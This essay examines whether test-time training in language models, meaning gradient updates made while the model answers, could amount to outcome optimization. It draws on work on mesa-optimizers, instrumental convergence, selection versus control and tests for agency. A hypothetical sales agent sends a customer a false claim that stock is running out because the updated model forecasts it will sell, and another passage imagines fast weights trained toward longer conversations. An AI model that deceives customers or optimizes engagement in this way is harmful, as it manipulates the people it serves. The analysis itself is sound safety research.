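# Optimizing internal parameters versus optimizing outcomes in the world

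## How a model trains itself while it answers

In artificial intelligence, *optimization* can mean two things. Parameter fitting means changing the numbers inside a model so that its outputs match data taken as given, as when a forecaster adjusts a weather model to fit last year's temperatures. Outcome optimization means choosing actions, plans or outputs for their likely effects on the world, as when a route planner picks the fastest route home.

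Most language models are trained only before release, but some newer ones also update their parameters during use, a practice called test-time training. People often defend this as harmless on the grounds that updating a model to better predict text it has just read is different in kind from choosing an action for its effects. To judge that argument, we need to know fairly exactly what such an update is.

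### Parameters, losses and gradient steps

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers score a prediction with a loss, a number that grows with the error. The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is zero when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Losses like this are called *self-supervised* because the right answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label them.

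The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one per parameter. A positive derivative means that raising that parameter would raise the loss. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its derivative:

new W = W − η × gradient

Here W stands for the weights and η (eta) for the step size. Training consists of many such steps over a large amount of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, and the weights normally stay fixed during it. A chatbot that picks up a user's name during a conversation has not changed its weights. In a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention layers process each new token using a stored record of every earlier one. This gives nearly perfect recall, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks instead compress all the text so far into a *hidden state* of fixed size, which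 they update with each token, so the computation per token stays constant but detail is lost.

### A layer with a small model inside it

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed the test-time-training layer, a recurrent network layer whose hidden state is itself a small machine-learning model with weights W. The layer updates this state by taking a gradient step on W.

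Each token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x, which three matrices turn into a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer first trains the small model to predict v from k. If the small model is linear, with weights W, its prediction is Wk, and the layer takes a gradient step on the squared error ‖Wk − v‖². If a similar key appears later, the prediction will be closer to v. The layer then applies the updated W to q and passes the result to the rest of the network.

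Here is one update worked through with single numbers in place of lists. If W = 0.5 and a token yields k = 2 and v = 3, the prediction Wk is 1, which is 2 below the target v, so the loss is 4. The derivative of the loss (Wk − v)² with respect to W is 2k(Wk − v), which here is 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. With a step size of 0.1, the new W is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the prediction is 2.6 and the loss is 0.16. A step size of 0.125 would have hit the target exactly, while 0.25 would have overshot to W = 2.5, giving a prediction of 5 and a loss of 4 again.

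Suppose the next token yields k = 1 and v = 1. The small model predicts 1.3, for a loss of 0.09 and a gradient of 0.6, and the step lowers W to 1.24. This reduces the loss on the second pair, but the loss on the first goes back up from 0.16 to about 0.27. One number cannot store both associations, because the first requires W = 1.5 and the second requires W = 1. Real layers use matrices, which can store far more, but a long text still fills their capacity.

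These steps change the parameters W, known as the *fast weights*. Sun and colleagues call this training the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* is the ordinary training before release, which sets everything else in the network, including the three matrices that make k, v and q. The inner loop changes only W, with the matrices held fixed as settings of the loss. The outer loop adjusts the matrices and treats W as a temporary state that the network computes on the way to its prediction. These adjustments determine the inner loop's task, because the matrices set which features of a token serve as the key and which as the value to recover.

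Sun and colleagues built networks of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, some with a linear inner model and some with a small two-layer neural network. They computed the inner gradients in batches of 16 tokens so that the hardware could work in parallel. In the 125-million-parameter network, they checked that the inner loop learns. A single step lowered the layer's loss on the current token, and over a sequence of 2,048 tokens the updated weights outperformed the starting ones by a growing margin. Both designs kept improving their predictions as the context lengthened to 32,000 tokens, as a Transformer does, whereas Mamba, a popular recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000. The neural-network version made the best use of long texts but was slow, because its larger state has to be moved in and out of the chip's memory.

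### The same step in models that people already use

With a linear inner model, the update is an older formula, the *delta rule*, which is used inside large public models. In the notation above, it is new W = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ, where β is a step size between 0 and 1. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) points out that this is one gradient step on half the squared error. (The half cancels a factor of two, so β = 0.2 gives the same move from 0.5 to 1.3 as η = 0.1 did.) When the key has length 1, β = 1 overwrites whatever the layer held for that key, and β = 0 leaves it unchanged. Two refinements, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), shrink the old state by a decay factor before taking the gradient step from the shrunken state, so older associations fade unless the text renews them.

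The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists KDA in 69 of the 93 layers. Another card, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, lists Gated DeltaNet in three of every four of the model's 60 layers. When someone chats with either model, it takes gradient steps on a squared error in dozens of layers as it processes each token. Engineers usually call these layers attention or memory and seldom call them learning, but the equation is the same under either name. It is therefore hard to treat test-time training as an exotic practice that could simply be left out of present-day AI.

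### End-to-end test-time training

Recovering v from k is a stand-in for the real task of predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method, TTT-E2E, that instead uses next-token prediction itself as the inner loss. The model processes a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the actual tokens, and takes a gradient step on the average cross-entropy.

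The inner loop is an old idea. Tandon and colleagues trace fast weights to the 1980s, and credit Tomas Mikolov and co-workers with *dynamic evaluation*, in which a language model keeps training on the text it is processing. The flaw in dynamic evaluation is that its outer loop prepares the starting weights W₀ as if they would never change, but the inner loop then changes them. During training, TTT-E2E instead runs the inner loop over each sequence as it would in use, scores every prediction with the weights at that point, and adjusts W₀ to lower the average score. This requires differentiating through the inner loop's updates, which means computing a "gradient of gradients".

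In the two-token example, an outer loop that left out the update would move the starting weight the wrong way on the second token, where k = 1 and v = 1. If the weight were still at its starting value, W₀ = 0.5, the prediction would be too low, and the derivative of −1 would lead the outer loop to raise W₀. But the first update has already moved the weight to 0.2W₀ + 1.2 = 1.3, so the prediction is too high. The derivative through the update is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12, which means that lowering W₀ would reduce the loss.

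Tandon and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a Transformer with its attention layers removed. The model could predict only from the latest token, so any memory of earlier tokens had to come from gradient updates. These updates barely helped when the starting weights hadn't been trained for them, but with weights that had, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

The full-scale version keeps attention but restricts it to a sliding window of the latest 8K (about 8,000) tokens. Older text survives only in the fast weights. The largest model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens, and the longest context is 128K tokens. The inner loop takes one step per batch of 1K tokens, or 128 steps over the longest context. Smaller batches gave better predictions in principle but made the process unstable and used the hardware inefficiently. The steps change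 only the MLP layers, the feed-forward parts between attention layers, in the last quarter of the network. In the 3-billion-parameter model, those are the final 8 of 32 layers, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). The fraction came from trials on a 24-layer model. Updating one or three layers left too little storage, so the model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six layers was enough, and updating twelve did about as well.

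Among the designs that Tandon and colleagues compared at 128K tokens, the sliding-window model went from the worst loss to the best when they added the updates and starting weights suited to them. Its lead over full attention was the same at every context length, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet did worse relative to full attention on long texts. Its computation per token does not grow with context length, so it processed a 128K context 2.7 times as fast as full attention on the same chip. NVIDIA's blog post *Reimagining LLM Memory* gives the speed-up as 35 times for 2 million tokens.

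TTT-E2E predicts better than full attention even before its first gradient step, during the first 1K tokens, when the two models perform identical computations and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it is harder for one set of weights to predict well across a whole long text than across only the opening stretch before an update replaces them. If so, part of the gain comes from the outer loop, and the gap to full attention is a poor measure of what the steps themselves contribute. The improvement they bring to the sliding-window model is better evidence of their contribution, since without them that model cannot carry information from far back in the text.

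Compression also loses details. In a standard test of recall, the model must find a pass-key buried in irrelevant text. At 128K tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. For a long random identifier, the figures were 64% and 3%. The fast weights keep whatever helps predict the text in general, and an arbitrary string doesn't help with that. Computing gradients of gradients also made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary Transformer at the short context length where most training happens.

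As of December 2026, TTT-E2E appears not to have been used outside research, but several groups have developed the idea further. TTT-E2E needs a special outer loop, which prevented its use on models that had already been released. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids this limitation by training fast weights inside an existing model to match a projection of the model's internal state at the next position. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B's by 3.7.

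*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) applies the steps to reasoning. Its model takes several gradient steps on the text of a collection of reasoning attempts at a problem, then answers from the updated weights. An outer loop has again prepared the starting weights, this time for the quality of the final answer. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* instead drops the prescribed inner loss. Its model learns during the outer loop how to revise the stored record of the context. The rationale is that a fixed loss and update rule may limit how much a model can learn from a few examples.

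### Four properties of an update

A step of the inner loop changes only the fast weights. TTT-E2E freezes the embedding, normalization and attention layers because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each block that is updated also contains a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge from the original training. In the 760-million-parameter version, 88 million parameters are fast weights. The step doesn't change the loss function either, but it does affect later outputs, because every token the model goes on to produce is computed using the altered weights.

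The loss for each update measures error in predicting tokens or, in the layer of Sun and colleagues, error in recovering one list of numbers from another within a single layer. It doesn't measure whether an answer is true, whether the user likes it, or what anyone does with it. The outer loop uses a broader loss, which in TTT-E2E covers the whole sequence, so it can shape a local update to serve a purpose beyond the text at hand.

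The model predicts each token with weights that have not yet been updated on it, and the inner loop computes a gradient only after the token arrives. The text is therefore a constant in the formula, and the derivative measures how the model's score on that text would change if its weights were slightly different.

When TTT-E2E processes a user's document, it trains on text from outside, but when it answers, it trains on its own writing. Once it has generated 1K tokens, it takes a training step on them, as it would on a user's text, and continues with the new weights. The data still precede the step, but earlier fast weights helped produce them. Tandon and colleagues ran one small check of this self-training. They gave their 3-billion-parameter models 8K tokens from books, let them write 8K more, and had a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, score the continuations. The text from TTT-E2E scored better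 than the text from full attention, and the roughly 20 samples they read looked reasonable. As they acknowledge, this is thin evidence about long stretches of self-training, because the models had no instruction training and a chatbot or a reasoning model might behave differently.

In TTT-E2E, the changes to the weights last for one sequence, and the next sequence starts again from W₀. In the KDA layers of Kimi K3, decay weakens each association even within a sequence. The gradient step itself doesn't require a reset. Most earlier forms of test-time training restored the original weights after each prediction, on the grounds that the test cases were unrelated. When cases follow from one another, there is a reason to keep the changes. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot arm that learned from its own video stream and improved much more when its weights were never reset.

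Designers of language-model agents have begun to make the same choice. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) distinguishes fast weights that serve as memory for one context from adaptations that a deployed system acquires and reuses on later tasks. The system checks whether an adaptation it already has is sufficient. Lasting changes do not require gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its weights by reasoning about them, and the edits persist.

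## The argument that such updates are harmless, premise by premise

A careful defender of test-time training could set out the case like this:

1. The update varies internal parameters, not actions.
2. It scores those parameters by their fit to data that have already arrived, not by their effects on the world.
3. It takes only a few small steps.
4. It has no access to the environment while it runs.
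5. Its loss is local, so it depends on the current piece of text or on a single layer and not on later events.

The update therefore gives no reason to expect manipulation or the pursuit of power and resources.

The fear in that conclusion comes from thinking about systems that search for effective plans. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any aim, so a strong enough search will tend to find plans for getting them. Misleading people is often effective too. AI safety researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. It requires several conditions, and each premise removes one of them. The search has to choose among plans, but an inner loop chooses among settings of the weights. The score has to reward a plan's success, but the error on a token that has already arrived doesn't depend on who gains influence afterwards. The search has to be strong enough to find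 a plan that isn't obvious, and a few small steps don't go far. It also needs some way to act on the world and observe the results. Finally, because the benefits of power usually come late, the score has to depend on events well after the present piece of text.

Suppose a customer's messages to a chatbot are hard to predict. The prediction error could fall because the model's weights change to fit the way the customer writes, or because the chatbot starts asking yes-or-no questions, whose answers are easier to predict. A gradient step on messages that have already arrived can reduce the error only in the first way, because changing the weights can't change what the customer wrote.

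The argument depends most on premise 2. Premise 1 rules out very little without it, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for what its actions bring about, also changes only parameters. If premise 2 held without exception, the other three premises would hardly be needed. Fitting a curve to last year's temperatures, for example, is still curve fitting after a billion steps. Anyone reassured by the small number of steps has partly conceded that a large number might be a worry.

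### A weak conclusion and a strong one

If the premises are true, they support a weak conclusion, that the inner loop adds no outcome optimization of its own. They don't show that the system containing the inner loop is harmless, because all five are about the update and a system has other parts. People who hear the argument may well draw this stronger conclusion.

Imagine a sales agent that runs on a model with test-time training. A planning program drafts several replies to a customer, uses the model to estimate how likely each one is to end in a purchase, and sends the reply with the highest estimate. The inner loop only fits the customer's past messages, and all five premises are true of it. Before any updates, the model might estimate a 20% chance of a sale for both an honest reply and a false claim that stock is running out. After a week of updates on this customer's messages, its estimate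 for the false claim might rise to 60%, so the planner sends the lie. The planner did the searching for an effective reply, so the weak conclusion still holds, but the manipulation depended on a forecast that the updates produced.

To get from the update to the whole system, a defender would need further premises, at least these:

6. No other part of the system chooses outputs for their effects, or, if one does, the updates don't make it better at doing so.
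7. The outer loop has not prepared the starting weights or the inner loss in such a way that fitting ordinary text produces behaviour aimed at outcomes.
8. The altered weights preserve whatever restraint earlier training gave the model, such as a refusal to help with crimes.

The sales agent does not satisfy premise 6. Premises 1 to 5 describe a single component, so they imply none of these additions. If "harmless" means more than "free of scheming", ordinary error also matters, because a model trained on a document full of wrong drug dosages gets better at predicting wrong dosages.

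The weak conclusion is still useful. If it is true, replacing full attention with TTT-E2E doesn't add a new source of scheming to the model, so safety researchers could keep focusing on the outer loop and whatever chooses the actions.

### What counts as an optimizer

Some of the disagreement about such updates is about the word *optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition central to the later dispute. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through plans, and so do learning algorithms, because they search through parameters. The definition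 therefore covers both parameter fitting and outcome optimization, and does not refer to the world.

Whether something is an optimizer does depend on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed it was an optimizer. You can always invent an objective that a bottle cap maximizes, such as a score of 1 for behaving exactly as the cap does and 0 for anything else, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that you learn nothing of interest by doing so.

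"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about the *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that is itself an optimizer because optimizing helped it perform well under the training process (the *base optimizer*). Its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In the paper's toy example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may competently navigate to some other red object.

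Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about "objective functions and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world", and did not think every optimizer was a cause for alarm. In a footnote, they say they assume that internal search is enough to expect a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. There is reason to doubt that a system must use search to fail in a harmful way. A small feedforward network that does no explicit search learned to head for the nearest key when trained in a simple environment of chests and keys. Commentators count this as the same kind of failure as the agent that goes for red objects. So even a proof that a system contains no optimizer would not establish the strong conclusion.

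Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and called the 2019 definition "very mechanistic". Hubinger mentioned one alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which a thing has goals if treating it as having goals is a good way to predict what it does. A test-time-training layer barely counts as having goals by that test, because the update equation already predicts its behaviour perfectly without any mention of goals.

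### Attention that amounts to a gradient step

Research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, provided a concrete case for the 2019 definition. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues build on their earlier finding that Transformers solve linear regression problems by gradient descent. The core of that finding is an equivalence simple enough to check by hand.

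Suppose a model has one weight, Φ, and predicts each number in the sequence 1, 2, 4 by multiplying the previous one by Φ. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). At Φ = 0, the gradient of the loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 changes Φ to 2. The model then predicts that 8 will follow 4.

A linear attention layer can reach the same answer without storing any Φ. Its keys are the earlier inputs, 1 and 2, its values are the numbers that followed them, 2 and 4, and its query is the current number, 4. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get 4 and 8, uses those as weights on the values to get 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40, and multiplies the total by 0.2 to get 8 again. This works for any numbers because both procedures do the same multiplications in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues describe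 Φ as an implicit fast weight, which exists in the model's short-term memory and not in its learned parameters.

Calling an update a "gradient step" therefore doesn't settle whether it is dangerous or safe. If taking such a step were dangerous in itself, or guaranteed safety, the same would be true of this attention layer.

It is less clear how often trained networks do this. The earlier work trained Transformers directly on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that training a model explicitly for in-context learning is very different from how the ability emerges in real language models. This objection applies less to the 2023 experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, which trained networks only to predict the next item, but the items were observations from simulated dynamical systems, not words.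 Their theory requires each position in the sequence to carry a copy of the previous observation, so that the layer has pairs to learn from. The trained networks made such copies, and at position 50, observation 49 could be read almost perfectly from the output of the first layer.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Lawrence Chan summarized the earlier paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and an argument followed in the comments. David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, complained that a reader could skim the summary and miss the headline, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice" (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*). Chan added the remark to the post.

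Another commenter granted that the networks technically run an internal optimization process, but argued that the important parts of the theory, such as the drift towards seeking power, depend on the function being optimized. If that function doesn't work out the real-world consequences of different outputs and grade the outputs accordingly, most of what people have written about dangerous optimizers doesn't apply. The commenter wrote that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize" and gave the example of a network containing a process that minimizes (x² − 2)², which would find the square root of 2 or its negative and do nothing else.

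Chan replied that the 2019 definition requires only a search and an explicit objective, and that the networks in the paper met it by using gradient descent to lower a squared error. A definition limited to power-seeking agents would also exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks, which seemed to Chan a bad result. But Chan agreed that these networks were not power-seeking, and that the paper gave no direct evidence that Transformers contain anything power-seeking. The paper should change the views only of people who had dismissed the danger because they thought neural networks couldn't implement an optimizer at all.

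The other commenter was willing to accept that a training process with no means of evaluating what different policies do in the real world will probably produce a mimic of its training data. The commenter saw little danger in a mimic unless some separate process did the optimizing. The planner in the sales agent is such a process. By making this exception, the commenter conceded the gap between the weak conclusion and the strong one.

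A further comment on davidad's side of the argument granted that the optimizers in the paper were not consequentialists, meaning that they did not judge options by their consequences. They only improved the fit of an internal representation to the data in the context. The finding still removed one reason for optimism, that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient or unnatural for training to find. It did not remove another, that training might favour internal optimizers that aim only for accuracy. The comment also predicted that someone would find consequentialist optimizers in Decision Transformers, which generate actions to match a desired reward.

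Both camps thought that the networks ran an optimization process and that this process did not evaluate consequences, but they disagreed about which point to emphasize. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* similarly distinguishes optimizing for a goal, where an agent acts on its environment to achieve it, from running a search as part of a task. It describes only the first as dangerous, though it opens with an admission of confusion about whether the distinction is real.

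The commenter nostalgebraist also denied that the networks contained an optimizer in any useful sense. Some programs can work out the derivative of any function they are given, while others only calculate one fixed formula that happens to be the derivative of something. The networks in the paper were of the second kind, so nobody could give them a new objective. Unless an optimizer has to be able to take a new objective, nostalgebraist argued, the label is empty, because for any program you can name some function that is highest when the program does what it does. The bottle cap example raises the same problem.

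Chan found the idea of an optimizer as a *retargetable* search attractive but hard to define. It was unclear whether a network would qualify if a prompt could switch it between three different losses, or if no prompt could do so but changing one internal parameter could. It was also unclear how much of the circuit you could change before you had built a new one instead of redirecting the old one. Chan suspected there might be no sharp boundary, as with "agent" and most other terms in the field.

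### How the positions apply to a test-time-training layer

Engineers build the gradient step into a test-time-training layer. Von Oswald and colleagues describe DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, as hardwired to take one such step per time point. The doubts that Shen and colleagues raise about ordinary language models therefore don't apply to these layers. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed the *mesa-layer*, which fits its values to its keys by solving the whole least-squares problem. Given the two associations from the earlier worked example, (2, 3) and (1, 1), the mesa-layer would directly compute the best fit, W = 1.4, if we ignore a small penalty on large weights. The two gradient steps ended at 1.24. Premise 3 therefore doesn't help show that such a layer is harmless, although the layer's objective has no more to do with the outside world than before.

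Hubinger and colleagues would presumably call the test-time-training layer an optimizer, since their examples of optimizers include learning algorithms. It is less clearly a mesa-optimizer, because training did not discover the inner loop, and they set aside as *meta-optimization* the case where a system is tasked with producing a good optimizer. The closest match in their paper is Universal Planning Networks, a learned system with gradient descent built in. Their question about mismatched objectives applies either way. The outer loop trains the model to predict tokens, while the layer's inner loop only recovers v from k. They would worry most if the inner objective extended to the real world, but a squared error between two lists of numbers gives no sign of doing so.

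The commenter who objected to davidad would count the layer among the functions that are safe to optimize, and would want to know what it was coupled to. Chan would insist on calling it an optimizer but would infer nothing about power-seeking from the name. In support of davidad's view, the layer shows that a network with an optimizer inside can compete with the best designs, and its use in most layers of Kimi K3 confirms this. It is weaker evidence that training would produce an optimizer unaided. None of them would say that the layer weighs consequences, so all of them could accept the weak conclusion, and none of their positions implies the strong one.

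For nostalgebraist, the answer would depend on the version. The delta rule is a fixed formula that adds β(v − Wk)kᵀ to W. Engineers derive it from the squared error, which the layer never has to calculate. To reduce the absolute error |Wk − v| instead, the layer would need a different rule. With the same step size of 0.1, that rule's first step in the earlier example would take W from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 1.3, and no setting of the keys, values and step size makes the delta rule match it in general. The outer loop can change what the layer memorizes but not the kind of error it reduces, so the layer is barely an optimizer by nostalgebraist's standard.

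TTT-E2E is different because it computes an explicit loss, and general-purpose software then computes the gradient, whatever the loss is. A developer could replace the next-token loss with a differentiable forecast of how long the user will keep chatting, and the same code would start pushing the fast weights towards longer conversations. This might work badly at first, because the outer loop prepared the starting weights for another task, but nothing in the code would prevent it. Premise 2 therefore holds for TTT-E2E because of the loss the developers chose, and gradient descent does not guarantee it.

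## Choosing among options and steering events

Premise 1 of the defence is that a test-time-training update varies internal parameters, not actions. This would make the update inherently safe only if optimizing quantities inside a computer were itself harmless. Several researchers have tried to draw a similar distinction between types of optimization, and their attempts are a good way to test the premise.

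### Selection and control

Abram Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Selection vs Control* in 2019 as a response to "Risks from Learned Optimization". He argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two very different clusters of processes.

The typical *selection* process is an algorithm such as simulated annealing. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries another. It can construct any candidate in the search space, evaluating one doesn't change the quality of the next, and only the final output matters. The typical *control* process is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and can steer, but it flies only one path, and every turn affects which turns are possible later. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection in the missile's situation with an imaginary device that could teleport you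 to any point in space and back, so that you could look for the target by trying different places.

A thermostat is a controller that does not search. Demski suspects the same of guided missiles, which can track a target with a simple model of the world while steering by fixed formulas. A chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well and every move counts, but it uses selection to pick each move, evaluating a great many before it plays one. Demski describes this as the best way we know to build a very powerful controller. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an internal search, so it covers the chess program but not the thermostat. Demski thought that systems start to look like agents somewhere between the two.

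The chess program is a problem for premise 1. Its search varies only numbers in memory that stand for moves and positions, and no piece on a real board moves until the search is over. If optimizing internal quantities were inherently safe, this search would be safe too, yet its purpose is to find moves that beat an opponent. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, which recasts Demski's distinction, compares searching the world itself (the territory) with searching a model of it (the map). It says that searching the map seems intuitively more powerful, and less like a thermostat and more like an agent. This is only an intuition, but it points in the opposite direction from premise 1.

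It is less obvious where the inner loop belongs. Ordinary training before release is selection, since developers run a huge number of steps and keep the final weights. In TTT-E2E, however, the model uses every intermediate set of weights to predict the next stretch of text. It never goes back to try a different update, and by the time it takes the next step the text has changed. Demski calls a process like this *online*, meaning that each outcome counts as it happens, and found the contrast between offline and online the best single way to separate selection from control. (It isn't perfect, because evolution is clearly selection but looks more like an online process.)

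To illustrate the contrast, Demski wrote that you probably wouldn't want to train a neural network by gradient descent in live code that serves users, because its performance can drop dramatically before it improves. Test-time training does train a network during live use, and it works because the outer loop has prepared the starting weights. By the online criterion, then, the inner loop is closer to the missile than to simulated annealing, although what it steers is its own accuracy.

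Demski ended up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of thing. You can study a selection process from outside by asking how its one final output does in the real world, as researchers do when they measure how well a trained network generalizes. You can also study a controller from inside by looking for its beliefs, goals and plans. Perhaps selection and control are two ways of analysing the same object, and a chess program needs both kinds of analysis. If so, premise 1 describes the update from inside, where only the weights vary. It doesn't settle what the model's words lead to in the world, which you can only see from outside.

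### Which part of the world ends up different

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes optimization in terms of whole physical systems instead of trying to identify an optimizer. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it. A team of builders with a blueprint and materials is an example, because if you remove a wall during the night, they put it back the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because if you move one ball, they all come to rest somewhere else.

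Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², the same function used as a harmless example in the exchange on LessWrong. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.001 moves the estimate to 1.004. If you overwrite the estimate while the program is running, the next steps start to correct the error, within limits. Overwriting it with −1 sends the program to the negative root, and anything above about 22 makes each step overshoot by more than the last. Flint insists that the target is a physical state of the computer, in which certain memory cells hold the right number.

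By the same reasoning, the inner loop pushes on the memory cells that hold W. In the earlier worked example with k = 2 and v = 3, the best value of W is 1.5, and each step of size 0.1 removes four fifths of the remaining gap. If someone overwrote W with 5 and the same pair kept coming up, the next three steps would bring it to 2.2, 1.64 and 1.528. If a user instead deletes half of a document and pastes in something else, the weights adapt to the new text, and nothing in the update tends to bring the old text back, whereas the builders would have restored it. This is a real difference between fitting a document and optimizing one, and it favours the defender, but it depends on which thing gets pushed towards the target and has little to do with whether the update is internal.

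Flint's account also makes it harder to rule out outcome optimization by inspecting one component of a system. A person working to make money needs a liver, but it would be odd to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes for money. Flint thinks such questions often have no answer, and that we should ask whether the person and their surroundings together form an optimizing system. In the sales agent described earlier, the planner and the updated model together would keep working towards a purchase after the customer raised an objection, so knowing that the inner loop only changes weights tells you very little about the system as a whole.

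The account is broad, and Flint accepts that optimization comes in degrees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system stronger, because it can then overcome more kinds of disturbance. The robot is also retargetable, since changing a few bits of its code could make it carry the ball uphill. A program that computes the answer in a single calculation, as the mesa-layer does, is an awkward case because there is no gradual approach to the target to disturb. The mesa-layer looks less like an optimizing system than a gradient step does, even though it fits the data better.

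### How far away the target is

A rock raises the same problem as the bottle cap, since you could say that it "wants" to do whatever it does. To rule this out, *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) proposes that we should only be interested in systems that optimize things far from themselves. Distance here means the number of intermediate layers in a diagram of what causes what. Someone who books a hall for a party next month is optimizing something distant, because a month of events lies between the booking and the party.

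On this measure, an inner loop's target is extremely close. In the layer of Sun and colleagues, a single multiplication turns W into the prediction Wk, and the loss compares that prediction with a value the layer already has. In TTT-E2E, the fast weights affect the loss through a few more layers of the network, but the effect stays inside the computer. When a commenter asked about agents that care only about what is right next to them, johnswentworth replied that such an agent would "mostly not be relevant to me", provided that it didn't care about distant things as a means either.

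The same post contains a reason to be careful with this measure. Suppose an agent chooses an action A for its effect on some distant event X, to which it assigns a value u(X). You can always define a new score on the action itself:

u′(A) = the expected value of u(X) if the agent does A

Choosing the A with the highest u′ is the same as optimizing the distant event. In the party example, u′ for booking the hall today is simply how good you expect the party to be if you book it. The post notes that the reverse doesn't always hold, since a system can optimize something nearby without this being equivalent to optimizing anything far away. (It also admits that it hasn't yet proved that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.)

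A short path from a variable to its score is weak evidence that a system is optimizing only its internal parameters. The score may be stored in the next memory cell and still estimate something that will happen next month, so you have to know what it estimates to tell whether the system is optimizing an outcome in the world.

### Whether a different world would change the behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

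Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse could learn this over many trials, it would start going left. It would also switch sides if the ice were so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. The mouse is therefore an agent whose goal is to get cheese.

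A thermostat fails this test. If you rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it is frozen and can't adapt. A model with test-time training isn't entirely frozen, so we can't rule it out for that reason and have to apply the test to it.

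Suppose a chatbot's users, who used to answer its yes-or-no questions with one word, began to reply with long stories. The update on any given stretch of text would be the same as before, because the formula includes only the text and not the users' reasons for writing it. The weights would adapt to predict the stories, but they would adapt in the same way if the chatbot's questions never reached anyone and it only read a log of other people's conversations. Kenton and colleagues count something as a decision only if it stops adapting when you cut off its downstream effects. The weights would still adapt to whatever text arrived if you cut the link between the chatbot and its users, so the inner loop is not choosing questions for the answers they bring.

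The inner loop may still count as an agent. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* takes the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues count the critic as a separate agent whose goal is to predict accurately. You can describe a test-time-training layer in the same way, as an agent that chooses W to keep (Wk − v)² low. The layer would choose a different W if v depended on k differently, and it would stop adapting W if W had no effect on the error.

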